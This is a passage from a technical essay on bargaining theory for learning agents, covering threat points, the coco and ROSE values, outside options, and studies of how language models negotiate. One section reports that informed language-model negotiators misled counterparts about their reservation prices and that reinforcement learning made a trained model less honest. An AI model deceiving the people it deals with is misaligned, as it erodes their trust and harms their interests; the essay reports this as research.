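u1 = 10 + d1/2 − d2.

Player 1 wants d1/2 − d2 to be as high as possible and player 2 wants it as low as possible, so the threat stage is a zero-sum game in this quantity.

| d1/2 − d2 | Player 2 threatens C | Player 2 threatens D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 threatens C** | −4 | −7 |
| **Player 1 threatens D** | 2 | −3 |
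| **Player 1 threatens H** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Player 1 guarantees 0.5 by threatening H, and player 2 can hold player 1 to at most that by threatening D. The solution is therefore (H, D), which gives a threat point of (3, 1) and a deal of (10.5, 4.75), with player 1 cooperating in a quarter of the rounds. The formula fails for (C, D), which leads to (2, 8) at the far end of the short segment, but player 1 would never threaten C.

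H produces the same payoffs whatever player 2 does, but player 2's threat still affects which threat is best for player 1. If player 2 threatened to cooperate in more than 70 per cent of the rounds, player 1 could get an even better deal by threatening D than by threatening H.

When player 2 defects, player 1 gets only 3 from H but 4 from D. By threatening H instead of D, player 1 lowers its own disagreement payoff by one unit and player 2's by four. The first change lowers player 1's agreed payoff by half a unit and the second raises it by four, so it rises from 7 to 10.5. Player 1 receives the lower payoff from H only if the talks fail.

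Other theorists, including Howard Raiffa in 1953, combined chosen threats with other bargaining solutions. In the example game, the optimal threats are still H and D under the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions. The table uses the usual ideal point.

| Solution | Security values, d = (4, 1) | Independent learning, d = (4, 5) | Chosen threats, d = (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | (11, 4.5) | (7, 6.5) | (10.5, 4.75) |
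| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | (9.33, 5.33) | (7.27, 6.36) | (9, 5.5) |
| **Egalitarian** | (8.67, 5.67) | (6, 7) | (8, 6) |
| **Utilitarian, unrestricted** | (12, 4) | (12, 4) | (12, 4) |

Player 1 does slightly worse with chosen threats than with security values. Security values combine the payoff from D with the damage from H, but a player who chooses a threat has to accept the loss it would cause them.

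### Side payments and the coco value

The calculation is simpler if the players can pay each other and value money equally. They then maximise their total payoff and bargain only over the payment. The frontier becomes a straight line along which one player loses what the other gains, and the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all split the surplus above d equally. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, call the result with chosen threats the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive".

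Let A be the table of player 1's payoffs and B the table of player 2's. Any game is the sum of two simpler ones:

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

In the first game, the players have identical payoffs and should pick the highest entry. The second is zero-sum and has a minimax value. The coco value adds the two results, so player 1 gets half the largest total payoff plus the value of (A − B)/2, and player 2 gets half the largest total payoff minus that value. Both parts are easy to compute, even for large tables.

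The largest total in the example game is 16, from (D, C), so each player starts with 8. The zero-sum part is as follows.

| (A − B)/2 | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | −0.5 | −3 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 4 | −0.5 |
| **Player 1 plays H** | 1 | 1 |

Its solution is again (H, D), with a value of 1, so the coco value is (9, 7). To reach it, player 1 would defect, player 2 would cooperate, and player 1 would transfer three of its 12 units to player 2.

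If the players instead split the surplus over the independent learning payoffs, (4, 5), each gains half of 16 − 9, or 3.5. The result is (7.5, 8.5), so player 2 now gets the larger share. Using the security values as the disagreement point would give (9.5, 6.5).

A player's chosen threat can be an action it would take anyway out of self-interest. In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. Each vendor does best at the beach whatever the other does, and if both go there, they earn $300 and $100. They would earn $680 in total if the second vendor went to the airport. The coco value is ($440, $240), so the first vendor pays the second $160 to stay away from the beach. Each vendor's best threat is to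 go to the beach, which it would do anyway without a deal.

Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only rule that satisfies five axioms:

- The players' payoffs add up to the largest possible total.
- A player whose payoff is higher than the other's in every cell gets the larger value.
- Adding a constant to a player's payoffs adds the same constant to its value.
- Adding an action that is equivalent to a mixture of existing actions changes nothing.
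- Giving a player an additional action never lowers that player's value.

The last axiom is meant to encourage players to reveal their options to an arbitrator. It covers harmful options too.

### Threats in stochastic games

*The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2015) extends chosen threats to games with many states. With side payments, the method first treats the players as a single agent and finds the policy with the largest total value, s. It then solves a zero-sum stochastic game, with value δ, in which player 1's reward at each step is its original reward minus player 2's. Player 1 gets (s + δ)/2 and player 2 gets (s − δ)/2.

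When players cannot make side payments, Kohlberg and Neyman multiply each player's payoffs by a scaling factor, apply the same method, and look for factors that produce an outcome the players can reach without such payments. In the example game, the factors are 1/2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. The largest scaled total is 10, and the value of the scaled difference game is 0.5. The scaled payoffs are therefore 5.25 and 4.75, or 10.5 and 4.75 in the original units, as before.

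They prove that every finite two-player stochastic game has exactly one such solution, with or without side payments and with or without discounting. The proof relies only on the fact that zero-sum stochastic games have a value. Without discounting, a nearly optimal policy may have to depend on the history of play as well as on the current state and time, so an agent may need memory to carry out a threat.

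One of their examples looks completely symmetric.

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays top** | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| **Player 1 plays bottom** | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

The feasible set is symmetric and both security values are 0, so a bargain based on them would split the maximum total payoff of 3 equally. But by playing top, player 1 gets one unit more than player 2, whatever player 2 does. The zero-sum difference game has a value of 1 for player 1, so the solution is (2, 1). Security values don't reflect this advantage because each is calculated from one player's payoffs alone.

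Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues (2013) showed in *Coco-Q* that agents can learn coco values with a variant of Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning updates an action's value using the best value available in the next state, while Coco-Q uses the coco value of the next state's payoff table. The algorithm provably converges, a guarantee that independent Q-learners in a game lack. However, the agents must be able to see each other's rewards and make binding payments.

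With three or more players, Kohlberg and Neyman consider every way of dividing the players into two opposing teams. Each team tries to maximise its own total minus the other team's. For three players with side payments, player 1 gets

s/3 + (δ1 − (δ2 + δ3)/2)/3,

where δi is the value of the game between player i and the other two. In Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), *Cooperative Strategic Games*, one of the axioms behind this value is that everyone gets the same amount if no group has an effective threat. Unequal shares therefore reflect differences in the ability to threaten. Without side payments, games with three or more players may have several solutions.

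### Whether a player can commit

Nash's model depends on an umpire who enforces threats as well as contracts because, as Nash explained, "to execute the threat will not be something A would want to do". In the example game, player 1 would rather play D than H once the talks have failed. If player 1 is free to reconsider, player 2 should expect D, and the disagreement point returns to (4, 5). Selten's concept of subgame-perfect equilibrium formalises this objection by requiring each player's plan to remain optimal at every later stage.

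Daniel Ellsberg made the same point about diplomacy in a 1959 lecture. Carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener or is irrational, so Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, treats making the threat plausible enough as the threatener's main problem. A threat can help the threatener even if it is only partly believed. If player 2 believes that player 1 will play H with probability c and D otherwise, the expected disagreement point is (4 − c, 5 − 4c), and the Nash solution gives player 1 a payoff of 7 + 3.5c. A threat that player 2 thinks is a bluff with probability 0.8 therefore raises player 1's payoff by 0.7.

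Real commitment is risky because talks sometimes fail. Suppose they fail with probability f whether or not player 1 commits to H. Committing raises player 1's payoff by 3.5 if there is a deal and lowers it by 1 if there is none, so player 1 gains on average whenever f is below 7/9. The loss from carrying out the threat is therefore a weak deterrent in this game, unless the threat makes failure much more likely.

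A principal could commit to a threat without Nash's umpire by deploying a fixed policy, provided it cannot replace the policy after the talks fail and the other principal can verify this. Repeated play may also help. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, extend Nash's approach to repeated games in which players can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in the original model.

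### Paying for harm

If commitment does work, a player profits from finding new ways to hurt the other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a 2022 post by Diffractor, describes a player who gains an option that costs it nothing and that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. Under the coco value, the first player can demand up to $500 for not using the option.

The same thing happens in the example game. Suppose player 1 finds a harsher version of H that still gives player 1 a payoff of 3. Each unit it takes from player 2's payoff raises player 1's Nash payoff by one unit, until player 1 reaches 12 and defects in every round. With side payments, each unit of extra harm raises player 1's payoff by half a unit, and the gains can continue past 12. Player 2 has the opposite incentive, since under the Nash solution it gains half a unit for every unit of protection against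 H. Both players may spend resources on an outcome that neither expects to occur.

Diffractor traces the problem to the last of the five axioms, which prevents an additional action from lowering a player's value. One might reject this axiom because of cases like the game of chicken. If a driver's car has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves. Adding a steering wheel makes the driver worse off, because the opponent now has a reason to demand that the driver swerve some of the time. A player might reasonably give way to an opponent who cannot avoid doing harm, but not to one who has chosen to threaten it.

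One commenter on the post replied that an agent free to choose its policy can decide to drive straight whenever bargaining breaks down, with or without a steering wheel. On this view, the coco value does not rely on an absurd hypothetical. The disagreement is about commitment, because the axiom is plausible for agents that can bind themselves to any policy but much less plausible for agents that will reconsider.

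### Equilibrium play as the baseline

Diffractor's first alternative is a disagreement point at which each player's fallback is a best response to the other's. The players then split the surplus equally. In the example game, the only equilibrium is (D, D), so the result with side payments is (7.5, 8.5), the same as with independent learning. Making H harsher doesn't change this result, because player 1 would not play H.

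*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, by Johannes Treutlein, compares the same two baselines and shows that a player can do worse under the Nash solution with the threat point than in a Nash equilibrium of the original game. This happens in the example game, where player 2 gets 4.75 in the threat deal but would get 5 at (D, D). Player 2 accepts the deal because player 1 has committed to H, which rules out (D, D).

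Treutlein's agents compromise without negotiating because each treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. Since nobody makes explicit threats, coercion arguably shouldn't affect the compromise. But Treutlein still uses bargaining theory to predict the compromise, and whatever justifies that might also make threats matter.

Treutlein also gives a strong argument against the equilibrium baseline when there are three or more agents. Two agents that cooperate may leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. If a group leaves and the remaining agents respond with equilibrium play, there may be no agreement that every group prefers over cooperating on its own. The threat point does not solve this, because the Nash solution can be unstable with either baseline.

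Many games also have more than one equilibrium. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring its recommendation. These are easier to compute than Nash equilibria and form a convex set, but there are usually more of them. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the game from the previous section with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2) for matching choices, the largest total is 5. With side payments, player 1 gets 4 if the fallback is the (4, 1) equilibrium, 2.5 if it is the (2, 2) equilibrium, and any amount in between if it is a suitable correlated equilibrium. The players would therefore have to bargain over the fallback first. The coco value of this game is (2.5, 2.5).

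When a game is repeated, an equilibrium can include harmful threats. Suppose the players of the example game follow a nine-round cycle, with (H, C) in eight rounds and (D, C) in one. Their average payoffs are (4, 4/3). If player 1 deviates, player 2 defects forever and player 1 averages at most 4. If player 2 deviates, player 1 plays H forever and player 2 averages 1. Neither gains from deviating, so the cycle is an equilibrium of the repeated game. Using it as d gives a Nash agreement of (10.67, 4.67), which is even better for player 1 than the deal from chosen threats. Requiring the baseline to be an equilibrium therefore excludes H only if the principals specify equilibria of the single round.

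Another argument in the comments on the post is that a principal can also alter its agent's preferences before bargaining. If player 1's reward is changed to its own payoff minus player 2's, as at the end of the previous section, the equilibrium fallback is (3, 1) in the original payoffs, the same as the threat point.

### The ROSE value and random choice

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, which is meant to ignore harmful threats without depending on which equilibrium the players choose. The simplest case is a game in which one player acts and the other can only pay. The acting player gets the highest payoff it could earn by considering only its own interests when it acts, and the paying player gets the rest of the largest possible combined payoff.

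Suppose player 2 in the example game can only play D, but can pay player 1. Player 1 then chooses between (2, 8), (4, 5) and (3, 1). Cooperating gives the largest total, 10, and player 1 can earn at most 4 without a payment. The ROSE value is (4, 6), so player 2 pays player 1 two units to cooperate. Removing H would leave the ROSE value unchanged, but would change the coco value from (6, 4) to (4.5, 5.5).

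The equilibrium baseline also gives (4.5, 5.5) here, but only while player 1 prefers D to H. If player 1's payoff from H were 4.01 instead of 3, the fallback would change from (4, 5) to (4.01, 1), and player 1's share would rise from 4.5 to about 6.5. A small change in player 1's own preferences could thus make H a valuable threat. The ROSE value would rise only from 4 to 4.01.

For two players who both act, the ROSE value does not change if each also gets a button that destroys some of the other's payoff, however powerful the buttons are. But there is no proof that it is the only threat-resistant value for such games, and some conditional threats still work against it. It can also give little to a player with something useful to sell. Under it, a baker who has already made a loaf and can only hand it over or throw it away should get about a cent for it, even if the customer values it at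 several dollars. To cover the cost of the ingredients, the baker has to secure the customer's commitment before baking.

Soileau (2008), in *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, also removes chosen threats, replacing them with a fair lottery. If the players fail to agree, the lottery selects one of them to pick the outcome, and that player must not hurt the other needlessly. In the example game, player 1 would pick (12, 4) and player 2 would pick (2, 8), for an average of (7, 6). Each player should reject any outcome that gives them less than their average payoff, which leaves the part of the frontier between (7, 6.5) and (8, 6). Repeating the argument on that part leads to its midpoint, (7.5, 6.25). H has no effect on the result, but the players must already have agreed to abide by the lottery.

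### A learned refusal

Reinforcement learners may also learn the value of a bad outcome during training. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network to make offers and another to accept or reject them. They negotiated over three issues, and the value of a deal shrank by 5 per cent each round. If they missed the deadline, they got the "conflict deal", a reward of −1 for both.

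At first, the accepting network took whatever it was offered, and the offering network kept most of the value. After about 1,600 epochs, the accepting network began to let negotiations end in the conflict deal. Both rewards fell to −1, and the offering network then learned to make fairer offers. Chang calls the accepting network's behavior a non-credible threat, since a perfectly rational player would accept any offer better than −1.

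In Nash's model, a player commits to a threat before bargaining and never expects to carry it out. Chang's accepting network had no way to commit, and it did refuse offers, which lowered its own payoff. Its refusals benefited it only because the other network was still learning and changed its offers in response, so they would achieve nothing against a network with frozen weights.

It is also unclear how far the refusals worked as a threat from the start. Elsewhere in the study, accepting networks sometimes waited too long for a better offer and missed the deadline. The first conflict deals in self-play could have been similar mistakes that happened to improve later offers. Calvano and colleagues' study of pricing algorithms gives clearer evidence of learned retaliation because the researchers deliberately provoked it.

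## Outside options and how language models use them

A negotiator that rejects an offer can keep bargaining or leave for good. Its impasse payoff is what it earns while the talks remain unresolved. Its outside option is what it gets by leaving, and negotiators call the best such option a BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). For example, a striking worker's impasse payoff is strike pay, and the outside option is a job elsewhere.

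Models of the bargaining process imply that the disagreement point, d, should contain impasse payoffs, and that an outside option only sets a minimum on what its holder gets from a deal. Economists have often put outside options in d instead.

### Alternating offers

In the best-known model, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two players divide a pie of 100. Player 1 proposes a split, and player 2 accepts or refuses. After a refusal, one period passes and player 2 proposes a split. They alternate until one accepts. Neither earns anything during the talks, and each period of delay multiplies the value of a deal by δ, which is below 1.

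Suppose that whoever makes a proposal expects to keep x. A player that refuses becomes the proposer one period later, so refusing is worth δx. The current proposer must offer that much and keeps the rest:

x = 100 − δx, and so x = 100/(1 + δ).

At δ = 0.9 the proposer gets 52.6 and the other player gets 47.4. Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium and that the players agree immediately. As the periods become shorter, δ approaches 1, the proposer's advantage disappears and each player's share approaches 50. If the players differ in patience, with discount rates ρ1 and ρ2, player 1's share instead approaches ρ2/(ρ1 + ρ2), so a player whose discount rate is twice the other's gets a third of the pie.

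Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared two reasons for settling. In one model the bargainers lose by waiting, and in the other the talks might end by chance after any refusal. As either pressure becomes very small, the outcome approaches the Nash solution "with the proper disagreement point chosen".

To see why impasse payoffs belong in that point, suppose the pie is worth 100 in every period, and the players earn d1 and d2 per period until they agree. A player that refuses an offer now gets its impasse payoff for one period and then makes its own proposal. If player 1 proposes first, its payoff is

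u1 = (100 − d2 + δ·d1)/(1 + δ).

This approaches (100 + d1 − d2)/2 as δ approaches 1, the Nash solution with the impasse payoffs as the disagreement point d. If player 2 earns 30 per period during the talks and player 1 earns nothing, player 2 gets 65.

An outside option of 30 has no such effect. At δ = 0.9, player 2 can refuse an offer and expect a later deal with a present value of 47.4, so it would not leave for 30. Player 1 knows this and can ignore the option. If the option is worth 60, player 2 would leave rather than accept less, so player 1 offers exactly 60 and keeps 40.

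The survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives the general rule. An outside option has no effect unless it is worth more than the player would get from the Nash solution. If one player's option is worth more, that player gets the value of the option and the other gets the rest. If both players' options are worth more, there is no deal. The table shows player 2's share when the impasse payoffs are zero and δ is close to 1.

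| Player 2's outside option | Share with the option in d | Share with the option as a floor |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50 | 50 |
| **30** | 65 | 50 |
| **60** | 80 | 60 |

The two methods also give player 2 different incentives to improve its option. If the option is in d, player 2 gains half a unit for each unit of improvement. If the option is a floor, player 2 gains nothing by improving it from 0 to 50, then gains a full unit for each unit above 50.

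Talks can also end without anyone choosing to leave, perhaps because a deadline passes or a third party intervenes. Let λ be the rate at which such accidents happen and b_i what player i gets after one. If the players earn nothing during the talks, the survey by Binmore and colleagues puts the disagreement payoff at

d_i = λ·b_i/(λ + ρ_i).

A payoff from accidental breakdown has its full effect on the bargain when the risk of breakdown is large relative to the players' impatience, and almost no effect when that risk is relatively small.

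### Where independent learning payoffs fit

Rubinstein's players interact only through the talks. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* contrasts such models with repeated games, in which the players' actions determine their payoffs in every period. Learning agents that share an environment may be bargaining and playing a repeated game at the same time, so the role of their independent learning payoffs depends on what happens during the talks.

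In the example game, these payoffs are (4, 5). If the agents act and learn separately while their principals negotiate, (4, 5) is what they earn during an impasse, so it belongs in d. If the agents stay idle until their principals reach a deal or give up, (4, 5) is a pair of outside options. If the agents stay idle but an accident might force the principals to deploy them without a deal, (4, 5) counts partly toward d. The table assumes that idle agents earn zero, that both principals are equally patient and, in the last row, that the breakdown rate equals the discount rate.

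| Role of the payoffs (4, 5) | Disagreement point | Nash agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Impasse payoffs** | (4, 5) | (7, 6.5) |
| **Outside options** | (0, 0) | (10, 5) |
| **Payoffs after accidental breakdown** | (2, 2.5) | (8.5, 5.75) |

Player 1 gains three units if the agents wait during the talks instead of learning, even though independent learning would produce the same payoffs either way. If the principals in Clifton's framework bargain before deploying anything, the independent learning payoffs are closer to outside options than to impasse payoffs, and using them as the disagreement point d overstates their effect.

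The rule applies more simply to other partners. Suppose the agents in the example game learn during the talks, so d is (4, 5), and player 2 could leave and earn 6 with another partner. The agreement (7, 6.5) already gives player 2 more than 6, so the agreement stays the same. If player 2's disagreement payoff d2 rose to 6 instead, the agreement would move to (6, 7). If player 2 could earn 6.8 with the other partner, the agreement would give it 6.8 and player 1 6.4.

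Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy agents did put alternative partners in d. In the earlier invented example, this changed the chosen contract in player j's favour. Under the floor rule, the first contract would stand, because it gave j a 0.14 probability of winning, already more than j's alternative of 0.13. But the floor rule assumes open-ended talks, and Diplomacy players must submit their moves by the end of each turn.

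### Tests with people

The floor rule also depends on when a player may leave. In the version above, a player can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other player always has a last chance to improve its terms. The survey by Binmore and colleagues describes a variant by Avner Shaked in which a player can leave after the other refuses, so a player making an offer can threaten to leave if it is refused. The variant has several equilibria, and the threat is credible in only some of them. Software agents that can close a connection at any moment may be closer to this variant.

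Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the floor rule, which predicts that an outside option is irrelevant unless the bargainer would actually take it, against the usual practice of putting outside options in the disagreement point d. The floor rule's prediction performed well by comparison among human bargainers. This supports the rule for people who bargain face to face or through a similar protocol, but not necessarily for markets with final offers.

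Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, compared two bargaining protocols. In the "bazaar", only the player responding to an offer could leave. In the "high-tech market", the proposer could also leave after a rejection. In theory, this makes the responder's threat to delay agreement not credible and gives the first proposer a much larger share. The results matched the theory only after Sloof allowed for a significant fraction of participants who disliked unequal outcomes. The smallest share that someone who refuses unequal splits on principle will accept is higher than their outside option alone suggests.

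*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a 2020 study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which buyers and sellers alternated offers. More patient buyers got lower prices, as Rubinstein's model predicts.

### Whether language models refuse bad deals

A language model negotiating for a principal should at least refuse any deal that is worse than its fallback. A test can check this only if the model can leave the negotiation. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) describes a price negotiation in which either player can leave and trade with a third party at its own valuation. This option yields no gain, but without it "rejection merely delays the game", which encourages players to accept bad prices.

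Weaker models often accept contracts that lose money for one party. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer that knew the state of demand negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller that did not. Models in the weakest tier accepted such contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and 0.0 per cent for the flagship models.

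*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) found equally consistent refusals with Qwen3-Next-80B. The model played the representatives of three groups, and a single "no" vote gave every group its fallback payoff. When an offer would have made one group lose points, that group's representative voted no in all 83 cases, and the representatives approved all 37 offers that helped everyone. In an earlier study with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, and each of the 15 left some group worse off. Without a veto, a group cannot rely on getting its fallback payoff even if its representative votes correctly.

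*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on business-school negotiations, cannot show how often models fail to walk away, because its main tests included only models that reliably walked away from a case with no mutually acceptable deal. That case was part of a screening that started with 326 models, and the main tests covered 13.

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on TERMS-Bench, a benchmark of 1,800 price negotiations against a simulated counterpart. In some episodes the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so the model should have walked away and any agreement counted as a failure. The strongest models closed nearly every feasible deal but differed in how much of the surplus they kept and how well they followed the rules. A model that accepted every offer would also have a perfect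 deal rate in the feasible episodes. The outside option was always worth zero, so TERMS-Bench tests whether a model respects a price limit but not whether it bargains differently when it has a better alternative.

In longer business simulations, models rarely leave a negotiation. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run an online shop for a simulated year and negotiate with suppliers. Of 12,060 completed sessions with honest suppliers, only 73 ended without a deal, and in 72 of those the model was the one to refuse. The models did bargain: Claude Opus 4.7 kept the largest share of the bargaining range, 0.81, and Kimi K2.6 the smallest, 0.60, while accepting the supplier's first quote would have given 0.50.

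### Whether a stronger position brings a better price

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) varied the negotiators' strength in *LLM Rationalis?*. A buyer who would pay up to $235,000 for a house negotiated with a seller who would accept as little as $225,000. Human pairs typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. Shah and colleagues then had copies of four small OpenAI models negotiate with each other. In some scenarios one side was strong, with a good BATNA and little time pressure, and in others one side was weak, with a poor BATNA and a lot of time pressure. The table gives the median price in thousands of dollars when the models also received details of the house and the local market.

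| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong seller** | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| **Weak seller** | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| **Strong buyer** | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| **Weak buyer** | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

Three of the four models reached the same median price whether the seller was strong or weak. With o4-mini, the strong seller got almost $9,000 less than the weak one. Only GPT-4.1-mini's prices moved clearly in the expected direction, and only when the buyer's strength changed. The models also tended to make larger concessions when they were strong, and the o4-mini buyer conceded fastest in the scenario where it had the advantage.

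A player can sometimes be right to ignore its BATNA. Under the floor rule, a better BATNA should not affect the price unless it is worth more than the deal the player would get anyway. But a player under less time pressure should get a larger share whatever its BATNA is. Shah and colleagues varied BATNAs and time pressure together, so in theory the price should have changed, but their experiment cannot show which one the models ignored. They also tested only small models from 2024 and 2025.

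Newer models did better in *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), in which a buyer and a seller negotiated over cheap goods such as rice or soap. Each side's fallback was represented by a reservation price, which is what it would pay or receive on the open market. Each model ran 80 negotiations per condition, with new reservation prices each time. When both sides knew both prices, all five models divided the surplus almost equally, with the seller's average share ranging from 43 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B to 50 per cent for GPT-5.5. The midpoint between the reservation prices moves whenever either price does, so these averages suggest that the models took both fallbacks into account. However, the averages could still hide large errors in both directions.

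Neither experiment can distinguish the floor rule from a rule that puts the fallback in d. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' game, the talks end automatically after six rounds, and if the two sides have not agreed, each gets only its fallback. The fallback is therefore the payoff from failing to agree and belongs in d. *PieArena* has the same structure, and Zhu and colleagues subtract each side's BATNA before calculating its share.

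That score would be misleading for open-ended talks. If player 2 has an outside option of 30 and gets half of a pie of 100, it gains 20 out of a total of 70 and scores 29 per cent, even though under the floor rule it should get no more than half the pie. A test of the two rules would have to hold time pressure constant, let the talks continue indefinitely and raise the outside option from well below half the pie to well above it. None of these language model studies did this.

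Language models respond to patience when they bargain. Liang and Xu told the negotiators how much value each side would lose per round of delay. These loss rates explained 90 per cent of the variation that their design could account for in how the surplus was divided. A principal can also tell its agent to act as if it would lose less from delay than it really would. Liang and Xu found that choosing this stated loss rate well raised the principal's actual payoff, and that the best rate depended on the model and its role.

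Bargaining outcomes also depend on the choice of model. When copies of the same model negotiated with each other under the same prompt, buyers got an average of 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which Claude agents traded books on behalf of the company's employees, likewise found that the underlying model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. A principal may therefore attribute a good deal to a strong fallback when it was due to the model.

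### Using the other side's fallback

A negotiator that knows the other side's fallback can offer just enough to beat it. In theory, this should help most when the other side lacks the same information, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues found the opposite. The table shows the average share of the surplus that went to the side that knew both reservation prices when the other side knew only its own.

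| Model | Informed seller's share | Informed buyer's share |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The informed side got less than half in every case. Uninformed negotiators based their first offers on the range of prices they considered possible, and in about two thirds of negotiations they asked for more than the other side could accept. Informed negotiators opened more modestly and conceded more. They also misled the other side about their own reservation prices, but this did not get them better prices. A language-model judge rated their honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true.

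Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar gap in negotiations over several issues at once. Models that were told about the other side's preferences described them accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. Opening offers influenced the final agreement more than the preferences did.

Ali's experiment separates the two skills within one model. The representatives always protected their own group's fallback, but the one proposing a plan often overlooked the other groups' fallbacks. Two of the four possible plans helped everyone, so a random choice would have produced about 30 mutually beneficial agreements in 60 games. Qwen3-Next-80B produced only six. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, which it could have worked out from the payoffs it already had, the number rose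 to 31.

Training can change how hard a model bargains. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit in these negotiations. It got better deals but became less honest. When they trained the buyer and seller together, the seller got more of the surplus than the buyer, and the total surplus was lower than with untrained models. Every deal in this game realises the full surplus, so the loss must have come from missed deals. Independent learning can therefore make negotiators worse at reaching agreements.

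### A walk-away threat against a recent model

Studies of the newest models are still scarce. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra negotiated for one of two groups dividing food, water and firewood for a camping trip. The model's score was the two groups' combined points. The other group's lead proposed a split worth 40 points in total, and GPT-6 Astra correctly replied that moving one package of firewood would raise the total to 42. The other lead then threatened to walk away, which would have left each group with 5 points, and the model accepted the 40-point split.

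The threat was weak by the logic of alternating offers. In this game, a package is worth 5 points to a group if it is the kind that group values most, 4 if it ranks second and 3 if it ranks last. The other group would have received 22 points from its own proposal, 19 from the model's and 5 from walking away.

Accepting was still reasonable if GPT-6 Astra was unsure that the other lead would act rationally. Holding out could gain 2 points but risked losing 30, so it was worthwhile only if the probability of a walkout was below 1 in 16. A model that considered only its own group would have had more reason to hold out, since it stood to gain 5 points from the extra firewood and lose 13 from a walkout. Holding out would then have been worthwhile if the probability of a walkout was below 5 in 18, or about 28 per cent.

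## Which disagreement point makes an agreement fair

The three candidate disagreement points in the example game are the independent learning payoffs, the threat point and the security values. The table shows the agreement each produces under the three bargaining solutions that use a disagreement point. For Kalai-Smorodinsky, the ideal point is based only on individually rational agreements.

| Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
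|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent learning, (4, 5)** | (7, 6.5) | (7.27, 6.36) | (6, 7) |
| **Threat point, (3, 1)** | (10.5, 4.75) | (9, 5.5) | (8, 6) |
| **Security values, (4, 1)** | (11, 4.5) | (9.33, 5.33) | (8.67, 5.67) |

The unrestricted utilitarian agreement is (12, 4) in every row.

All three agreements lie on the long segment of the frontier, where u2 = 10 − u1/2.

1. **Nash.** The formula for a straight frontier gives u1 = 10 − d2 + d1/2 = 10 − 1 + 1.5 = 10.5, so u2 = 4.75.
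2. **Kalai-Smorodinsky.** Player 1 can get at most 12, and player 2 can get at most 7.75 if player 1 still gets 3. Their largest possible gains are therefore 9 and 6.75. If each gets a fraction t of its largest gain, the payoffs are (3 + 9t, 1 + 6.75t). This point reaches the frontier at t = 2/3, which gives (9, 5.5).
3. **Egalitarian.** If each player gains g, the payoffs are (3 + g, 1 + g). This point reaches the frontier at g = 5, which gives (8, 6).

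Moving d from the independent learning payoffs to the security values raises player 1's Nash payoff by 4, from 7 to 11. Switching from the egalitarian to the Nash solution at a fixed d raises player 1's payoff by at most 2.5, from 8 to 10.5. Principals who use the Nash solution here therefore have more at stake in choosing d than in choosing between those two rules. The choice of d changes player 1's payoff less under the egalitarian solution (by 2.67) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution (by 2.06).

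The rows differ only because player 1 has the action H. Without it, all three disagreement points would be (4, 5).

### What a fair deal might require

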